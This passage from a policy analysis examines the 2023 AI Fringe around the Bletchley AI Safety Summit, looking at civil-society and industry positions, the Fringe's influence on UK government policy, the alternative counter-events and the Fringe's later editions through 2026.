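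They disagreed more about how the government should act.

| Issue | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Comprehensive new legislation, with legal duties on those who develop, deploy and use AI | Rules specific to each context, based on risk and developed in close partnership with industry |
| AI Safety Institute | A wider remit, covering all types of model and how products work in real settings | No position given |
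| Work | A new bill on AI in the workplace, and consultation with workers and their representatives | Retraining, visas for skilled workers and better digital literacy |
| Public trust | Compulsory transparency about where AI is in use and what it does | Public education, examples of successful uses and clear information inside products |

On regulation, the industry position was much closer to existing government policy. Its contributors supported the approach in the 2023 white paper, which left existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields, but they wanted someone to monitor uses that cut across fields. They also suggested that better-informed users would make the government less reliant on "one-size-fits-all" rules. The civil-society contributors thought the current system was insufficient, and cited strong evidence that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at the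 summit do not make companies put safety first.

The panel's views were closer to those of civil society. Its members wanted laws with consequences and asked why the UK was not developing stronger ones when the European Union was. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one asked. They also rejected the idea that the government could create trust through communication campaigns, a view in tension with the industry proposal to showcase successful uses of AI.

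### What reached the government

Some officials heard the panel. Arthur met its members on the Thursday, and Tennison and Davies say it presented its findings to people from government, among others. But the respondents Davies names came from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, congratulated the members and agreed that the debate had not heard enough from "the people". In December, techUK had two panel members open its Digital Ethics Summit. These responses were friendly, but neither Walker nor techUK could adopt a recommendation about how the UK governs AI.

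Ministers gave no comparable reply. Donelan had called events like the Fringe "absolutely crucial" on its opening morning. When she made a statement to the House of Commons about the summit ten days later and took questions from MPs, nobody mentioned the Fringe or the panel (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She could have cited the Fringe when the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why the summit had excluded the creative industries, which had been discussed there, but she pointed to the government's own roundtables instead.

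The next opportunity was the government's response to its white paper consultation, published on 6 February 2024. In the foreword to the *Perspectives* paper, the editors were encouraged to see "some of the issues raised at the AI Fringe reflected" in the response, including bias, privacy and skills. They did not say that the Fringe had put them there, and there is little reason to think it had. Before the summit, the government had already acknowledged the risk of discrimination and announced a £118 million skills package. The *Perspectives* paper came out 20 days after the response, too late to affect it.

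The panel's recommendations were available in time to inform the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Its introduction lists the sources of the response as the public consultation, the achievements of the summit and "themes from our engagement ahead of the Summit", but not the Fringe. The department promised to involve regulators, academia, civil society and industry in its next consultations, but did not list the ordinary citizens whom the panel wanted to be central to decisions.

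The response did move somewhat towards binding rules by making a case for future legal requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose models. This resembles what the panel wanted, but Labour had also been calling for it in Parliament, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) attributed the tougher approach to the emergence of general-purpose AI. The timetable had not changed much. Donelan had told MPs in November that the government would "eventually have to legislate" but should not rush, and the response repeated that position. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the opening speaker still described the government's approach as largely "wait-and-see" and voluntary (Westminster Brief).

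Efforts to involve citizens made no quick progress either. At a conference in March 2024, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had spoken at the Fringe's closing session, was asked about opportunities for meaningful public engagement. She said she knew of no consultation process that would achieve it, though one would be "very interesting". Helena Hollis of Connected by Data and Margaret Colling, a panel member, spoke at the same conference about such a process, which they had just run.

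Connected by Data kept the panel going itself, with monthly meetings on Zoom. It promised support until the end of March, asked for sponsors, and urged the hosts of future summits to run similar reviews (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7*, 2024). A research project called Public Voices in AI, funded by Responsible AI UK, then commissioned the organisation to run a new advisory panel of six people with experience of public engagement on AI. In November 2024 that panel gave DSIT officials its views on early designs for a "digital centre of government" (Connected by Data, *Public Voices in AI*). The panel reached officials directly while plans could still change, but there is no record of what they did with its advice. It had a more visible effect on the researchers, who took its advice and published their findings as a web comic (University of Sheffield, *Improving AI is reliant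 on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*).

Industry also gained access to officials under the Fringe's name. On 4 February 2025, before the Paris AI summit, DSIT and the AI Fringe held a webinar where techUK's members could question officials and give feedback. techUK's *AI Safety and Security* (2024), a page the trade body later updated, says the webinar ensured that the UK tech industry's perspectives "were heard".

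Tennison now has a more formal role as chair of the Government Digital Service's advisory panel on responsible AI. The panel first met in March 2026 and has begun advising teams on projects such as AI tutoring tools. Nothing connects her appointment to the People's Panel, and the advisory panel's members are specialists and frontline staff rather than people chosen by lot. Tennison (2026) acknowledges in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that it cannot represent all the communities affected by AI in public services. A permanent citizens' assembly on AI would come closer to what the People's Panel asked for, but it is still only a recommendation in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

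## Did observers see the Fringe as a wider debate or as a consolation?

Most published assessments of the Fringe are favourable, and most come from people who helped run it or spoke at it. Nobody seems to have written at the time that it was a consolation prize for those left out of Bletchley, although it is easy to make that argument from what people did write. Some organisations came close to holding both views, because they thought the Fringe had widened the discussion but not the group of people making decisions.

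### The favourable verdicts

The editors wrote in the foreword to the AI Fringe paper that the event "succeeded in bringing diverse views together" in discussions that were deliberately open to the public. The industry contributors also called it a success, and took it as evidence that many parts of society want to discuss AI. They warned that leaving out underrepresented groups could damage those groups' interests and slow their adoption of AI. The concern about adoption is partly commercial, since companies that sell AI gain from wider use. Before the event, Angie Ma of Faculty had expected the timing to help, because the summit would put "all eyes on the UK".

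The DRCF, whose member regulators had a panel on the Thursday, praised a "full and varied agenda". The British Academy, a Fringe partner that also had a place at Bletchley, credits the Fringe with bringing "a broad and diverse range of voices into the conversation". The organisers use the same words at the front of their own paper, so the academy's praise is not much of an independent judgement.

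Gina Neff left the fullest account by an academic participant. She enjoyed meeting so many interesting people and described the first two days as "expanding the canvas" (Neff). She saw the Fringe as an addition to the summit rather than a rival. She thought the summit was useful for bringing research together and anticipating safety problems internationally, and she was pleased that Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson would be at Bletchley to speak for sociotechnical approaches, which study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Neff was something of an insider, since she headed the strategy group at Responsible AI UK, which was a Fringe partner and a summit guest.

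Neff's diary also contains one of the week's few remarks bearing on the limits of the Fringe itself. On the Monday, Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub described her own journey to get into the UK, then asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who cannot get a visa. The number was probably a figure of speech. The session gave Neff a sense of "what is lost when we close access to these conversations".

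Bonyo's point applies to the Fringe as much as to Bletchley. Although the organisers could make registration free, they had no control over who could enter the UK, so a lawyer in Nairobi without a visa could only watch online.

An investor's newsletter offered a more detached description. Air Street Press' *Tur(n)ing the Tables* contrasted a summit concerned mainly with long-term risks with a "wider" Fringe that discussed more immediate questions about applications and regulation. On this view, the two events divided the work between them. That reasonably describes the programmes, but the open letter's signatories objected to the division itself. They wanted governments to discuss present harms at the summit, where there was an international agreement to influence.

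### The case for calling it a consolation

There was plenty of critical coverage in October and November 2023. Connected by Data's November newsletter linked to dozens of articles and statements about the week. A New Scientist headline reported that critics called the summit a "photo opportunity", and a Guardian headline said Sunak's AI plan had "no teeth". None of the critical headlines mentions the Fringe. The articles themselves may include some criticism of it, but if many people had thought it was a distraction or a way to promote its corporate backers, that criticism would probably have been more prominent.

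The two writers who came closest to describing the Fringe as a consolation both liked it. One was Connected by Data, which five days before the summit counted down to "(frontier) AI policy Christmas" and told its readers, "Most of us are on Santa Sunak's naughty list". It then recommended the Fringe to those not going to Bletchley, and its events listing repeated the words "AI Fringe" eight times. The joke was aimed at the guest list, but the piece still presents the Fringe as somewhere to go for people the government had not invited.

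Digital Science, whose FuturePub evening had benefited from the Fringe's publicity, was more direct. It noted that the summit was closed and that people had criticised its narrow range of participants, "but luckily the AI Fringe" had given everyone a chance to discuss AI. This is close to the consolation reading, but the company was grateful for the Fringe and did not suggest that anyone had planned it as a consolation.

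The charge therefore has to be inferred, roughly as follows. The letter's signatories asked for an equal seat at the table, and the Fringe let people speak at a separate event. It had no say over the summit's agenda, the Bletchley Declaration or the work that followed. Yet Donelan could point to it as a wider debate, at no cost to the government. Companies that attended the summit helped to back the Fringe and spoke at it, so they could appear open to challenge without giving up any influence.

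Each of these steps has some support, but together they show only that the Fringe was convenient for the government and some companies. The stronger claim, that it reduced the pressure to open up the summit, would need evidence such as an official refusing a request for a place by pointing to the Fringe, or a critic going quiet after getting a speaking slot there. Neither is on record. The open letter came out on the Fringe's opening day, and civil-society guests at Bletchley complained about their small number several days into the Fringe.

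Better support for part of the charge comes from inside the Fringe. In their chapter of the AI Fringe paper, published in February 2024, months after the event, the civil-society contributors wrote that the Fringe had emerged partly to increase the representation of public and civil-society voices "in the discussion". They also wrote that there was "currently an absence of public and civil society voices in AI policy decision-making". They wanted both groups involved in policymaking at the technology department, in the government's scanning for future AI risks, and in the AI Safety Institute. They added that much of the work shown at the Fringe depended on goodwill because civil-society organisations lacked proper funding. These contributors valued the event but did not treat it as a replacement for access.

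### Partners, signatories and guests

The Fringe's partners were not mostly organisations that had signed the open letter and had no place at Bletchley. One might have expected such partners if the Fringe had been a consolation for the excluded.

| Organisation | Fringe partner | Named as a signatory | On the Bletchley list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open Data Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
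| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Now Institute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connected by Data | No | Yes | No |
| TUC | No | Yes | No |

The signatories here are only the ones that Cantwell-Corn and Computer Weekly name, out of more than 100. Mozilla had its place at the summit as the Mozilla Foundation.

Ten organisations appear on both the Fringe's full partner list and the UK Government's list of summit guests. They are four of the seven civil-society partners, three of the five academic and professional bodies, and three of the 12 industry partners. Civil-society partners were therefore more likely than industry partners to have a place at Bletchley. This weakens the simplest version of the substitution argument, in which civil society was given the Fringe instead of the places at the summit that went to companies.

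It does not help the unions, though, since they appear on neither list.

The overlap shows that backing the Fringe was not a sign of having been left out of the summit. Mozilla, for example, signed a letter attacking the summit, accepted a place there and supported the Fringe, all in the same week. Individuals' involvement overlapped too. Tabitha Goldstaub, the former AI Council chair who had signed the letter, caught up with Neff and with Jon Lenson, the chief executive of Milltown Partners, on the Thursday of the Fringe (Neff).

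The partners' motives are unclear, because the list of partners does not show whether those without a place at Bletchley joined before or after learning this. The Open Data Institute is the most likely to have wanted more from the summit and settled for the Fringe. But it took an active part in the Fringe, where its global head of policy, Resham Kotecha, moderated the session with Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith, and it may well have joined anyway. Fourteen partners were missing from the Bletchley list, including Barclays, Workday and Clifford Chance, and there is no sign that those three wanted to be on it.

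Google DeepMind's motives are just as hard to read. A sceptic would say the company was buying goodwill, while a supporter would say it wanted a broader conversation than the summit allowed. Both explanations fit the facts, and both could be true.

### The AI and Society Forum

Critics of the summit also ran their own events. The AI and Society Forum, held on Tuesday 31 October, is the clearest case of people building a substitute after failing to get access, more so than the Fringe. Rachel Coldicutt's organisation Promising Trouble, which promotes community power over technology, produced it with help from others. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) wrote that many people in civil society had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. With less than a month to go, she had concluded that this would not happen.

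Coldicutt argued that AI safety is mainly "an issue of power and influence", but that technologists tend to treat it as a technical puzzle. She pointed out that the government's press release announcing the summit quoted five companies and nobody from academia or civil society. The Forum was for campaigners, activists and people with direct experience of the problems, especially those "who aren't supported by big institutions". It had 154 free tickets, and attendees were to shape most of the day, apart from a couple of keynotes.

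Coldicutt (2023) reports in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* that about 150 people attended the event. Its 40 contributors and 18 sessions covered subjects including racial bias, automation in education, labour organising, and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Ed Husic, the Australian minister for industry and science, visited for what Coldicutt called a "side conversation". A critical event could therefore attract a minister too, though she does not report what he discussed.

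Connected by Data's workshop at the Forum gave participants 45 minutes to design a different summit. It tried to offer an alternative, which the summit's critics were often accused of not doing. Freeguard recorded the results in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* The participants began with 12 challenges for AI governance identified by a House of Commons committee, from bias and privacy to existential risk. The organisers added the environment, democracy, people power and competition. The participants felt that the list was still about things and not people, so they added more, including equity, hidden labour and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

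They then voted. All five themes they chose came from the additions and none from the committee's original 12:

- **People power:** citizens' juries, access to leaders, and company structures such as cooperatives that give a say to people other than shareholders.
- **Equity:** open foundation models (the large general models on which other products are built), guaranteed data rights, and computing power as a basic utility.
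- **Democracy:** a treaty committing countries to regulatory standards that reflect democratic values and a range of perspectives.
- **Regulatory capture:** a government framework on AI and human rights, and international agreement to put people and the planet ahead of shareholders' profits.
- **Economic growth:** growth that is stable, benefits everyone and gives people more free time.

None of the summits that participants proposed was about existential risk, although it was among the options. This is partly because the Forum had attracted people who already thought Bletchley's focus was too narrow. The proposals are also much vaguer than a summit agreement would need to be, which is unsurprising after 45 minutes' work. At the end, the participants each gave Bletchley their advice in about five words. The answers ranged from "Resist AI" to "Please make this work well", and one person wrote,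 "I don't feel represented there".

### The People's AI Summit

The People's AI Summit, on the afternoon of Monday 30 October, was more confrontational. The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation concerned with democracy, data rights and disinformation, led the coalition behind it. The organisers called it "an antidote to the government's Summit" in The Citizens' press release *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023). They demanded competition to break up monopolies, regulation that put privacy and safety first, aggressive oversight to prevent discrimination, and emergency action by the large platforms against AI-generated election disinformation.

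The event was a livestreamed discussion with a moderator and eight speakers. *The People's AI Summit*, by The Citizens, lists Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, and Gale Anne Hurd, a producer of *The Terminator*, along with Amba Kak of AI Now and the researcher Deborah Raji. Kak and Raji went on to the Bletchley summit, so even the most hostile outside event shared speakers with it. The Citizens also targeted people in and around Bletchley Park with AI-generated advertisements accusing Sunak of letting technology platforms set the agenda.

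One speaker, Cori Crider of the legal campaign group Foxglove, complained that the summit had no regulators, which made it "just a talking shop". The government's guest list does not name any UK regulators. The Fringe had four of them on one panel that week, so it supplied what Crider thought was missing, though not at the summit, where she wanted it.

### Control, money and message

Milltown and its partners chose the speakers at the Fringe. At the Forum, attendees had much of that power. The Citizens' coalition picked the line-up for its own event and members of the public watched online, so that event, despite having "People's" in its title, probably gave ordinary people the least to do of the three.

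None of the three published a budget. The Fringe did list its partners, half of them from industry. Coldicutt named no sponsor for the Forum, and The Citizens named none for its event, though Coldicutt mentioned that her group of organisations earns part of its income from clients. The critics' events had no visible corporate backing, but they may have had some that was undisclosed.

The three differed most in their messages. The Fringe took no common position, while the Citizens had a list of demands and a named opponent, and the Forum had a slogan about making AI work for eight billion people instead of eight billionaires. A shared position is easier to campaign on. But Donelan, a minister, opened the Fringe, and no minister was likely to open an event that was buying advertisements against the prime minister.

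The people involved did not treat these events as rivals. Connected by Data advertised all three in the same newsletter. Abeba Birhane gave a keynote at the Forum on the same Tuesday that she helped the People's Panel make sense of the Fringe. Coldicutt's organisation, Promising Trouble, later contributed to the civil-society chapter of the AI Fringe paper, the Fringe's main publication, which suggests that it did not regard the Fringe as a sop or a corporate front.

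Not all the alternative events were held by critics of the summit's subject. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, held its own talks on the eve of the summit (Connected by Data).

### Later editions of the Fringe

The Fringe continued after 2023, but mostly in smaller forms. The edition of 5 June 2024, held after the Seoul summit, lasted half a day and consisted mainly of two panels, one on progress in AI safety and one on responsible AI. AIhub described the Fringe's goals in almost the same words as in 2023, but it now said the platform was for "all communities" and no longer mentioned historically underrepresented ones. The site may only have shortened the sentence.

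Neff spoke on the second panel with the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, Polly Curtis of the think tank Demos, and Kotecha. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) reports that she called for more seats at the table and expressed concern about the lack of civil society and Global South issues at Bletchley. She had taken part in the first Fringe but evidently still considered the question of access unsettled, and she raised it again at the second.

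The 2025 edition was larger and returned to the British Library around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its second day, 12 February, ran from 8.30 am to 5.30 pm. RAi UK's *AI Fringe 2025* advertised a session with examples of responsible AI projects from Asia, Latin America and Africa, which partly addressed the gap that Bonyo and Neff had identified. The British Academy held a panel on how the social sciences, humanities and arts could help align AI with the public interest.

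In 2026 the Fringe and techUK held a panel discussion and drinks reception about the India AI Impact Summit. The planned speakers, from civil society, industry, academia and the UK government, had been in India. Milltown Partners presented the evening as a chance to "connect with fellow leaders shaping the future of AI policy" and gave the address only to those who registered. That sounds more like a professional reception than the five days of public sessions in 2023. The first Fringe began two days before the summit it accompanied, whereas the 2024 and 2026 events came afterwards, when participants could discuss the results but no longer influence them.

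The complaint about Bletchley came up again before Ireland's invitation-only AI summit in October 2026. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 37 of 45 speaking slots for business, one for a trade unionist and none for any other civil-society organisation. Union organisers were preparing a Workers' AI Counter Summit.
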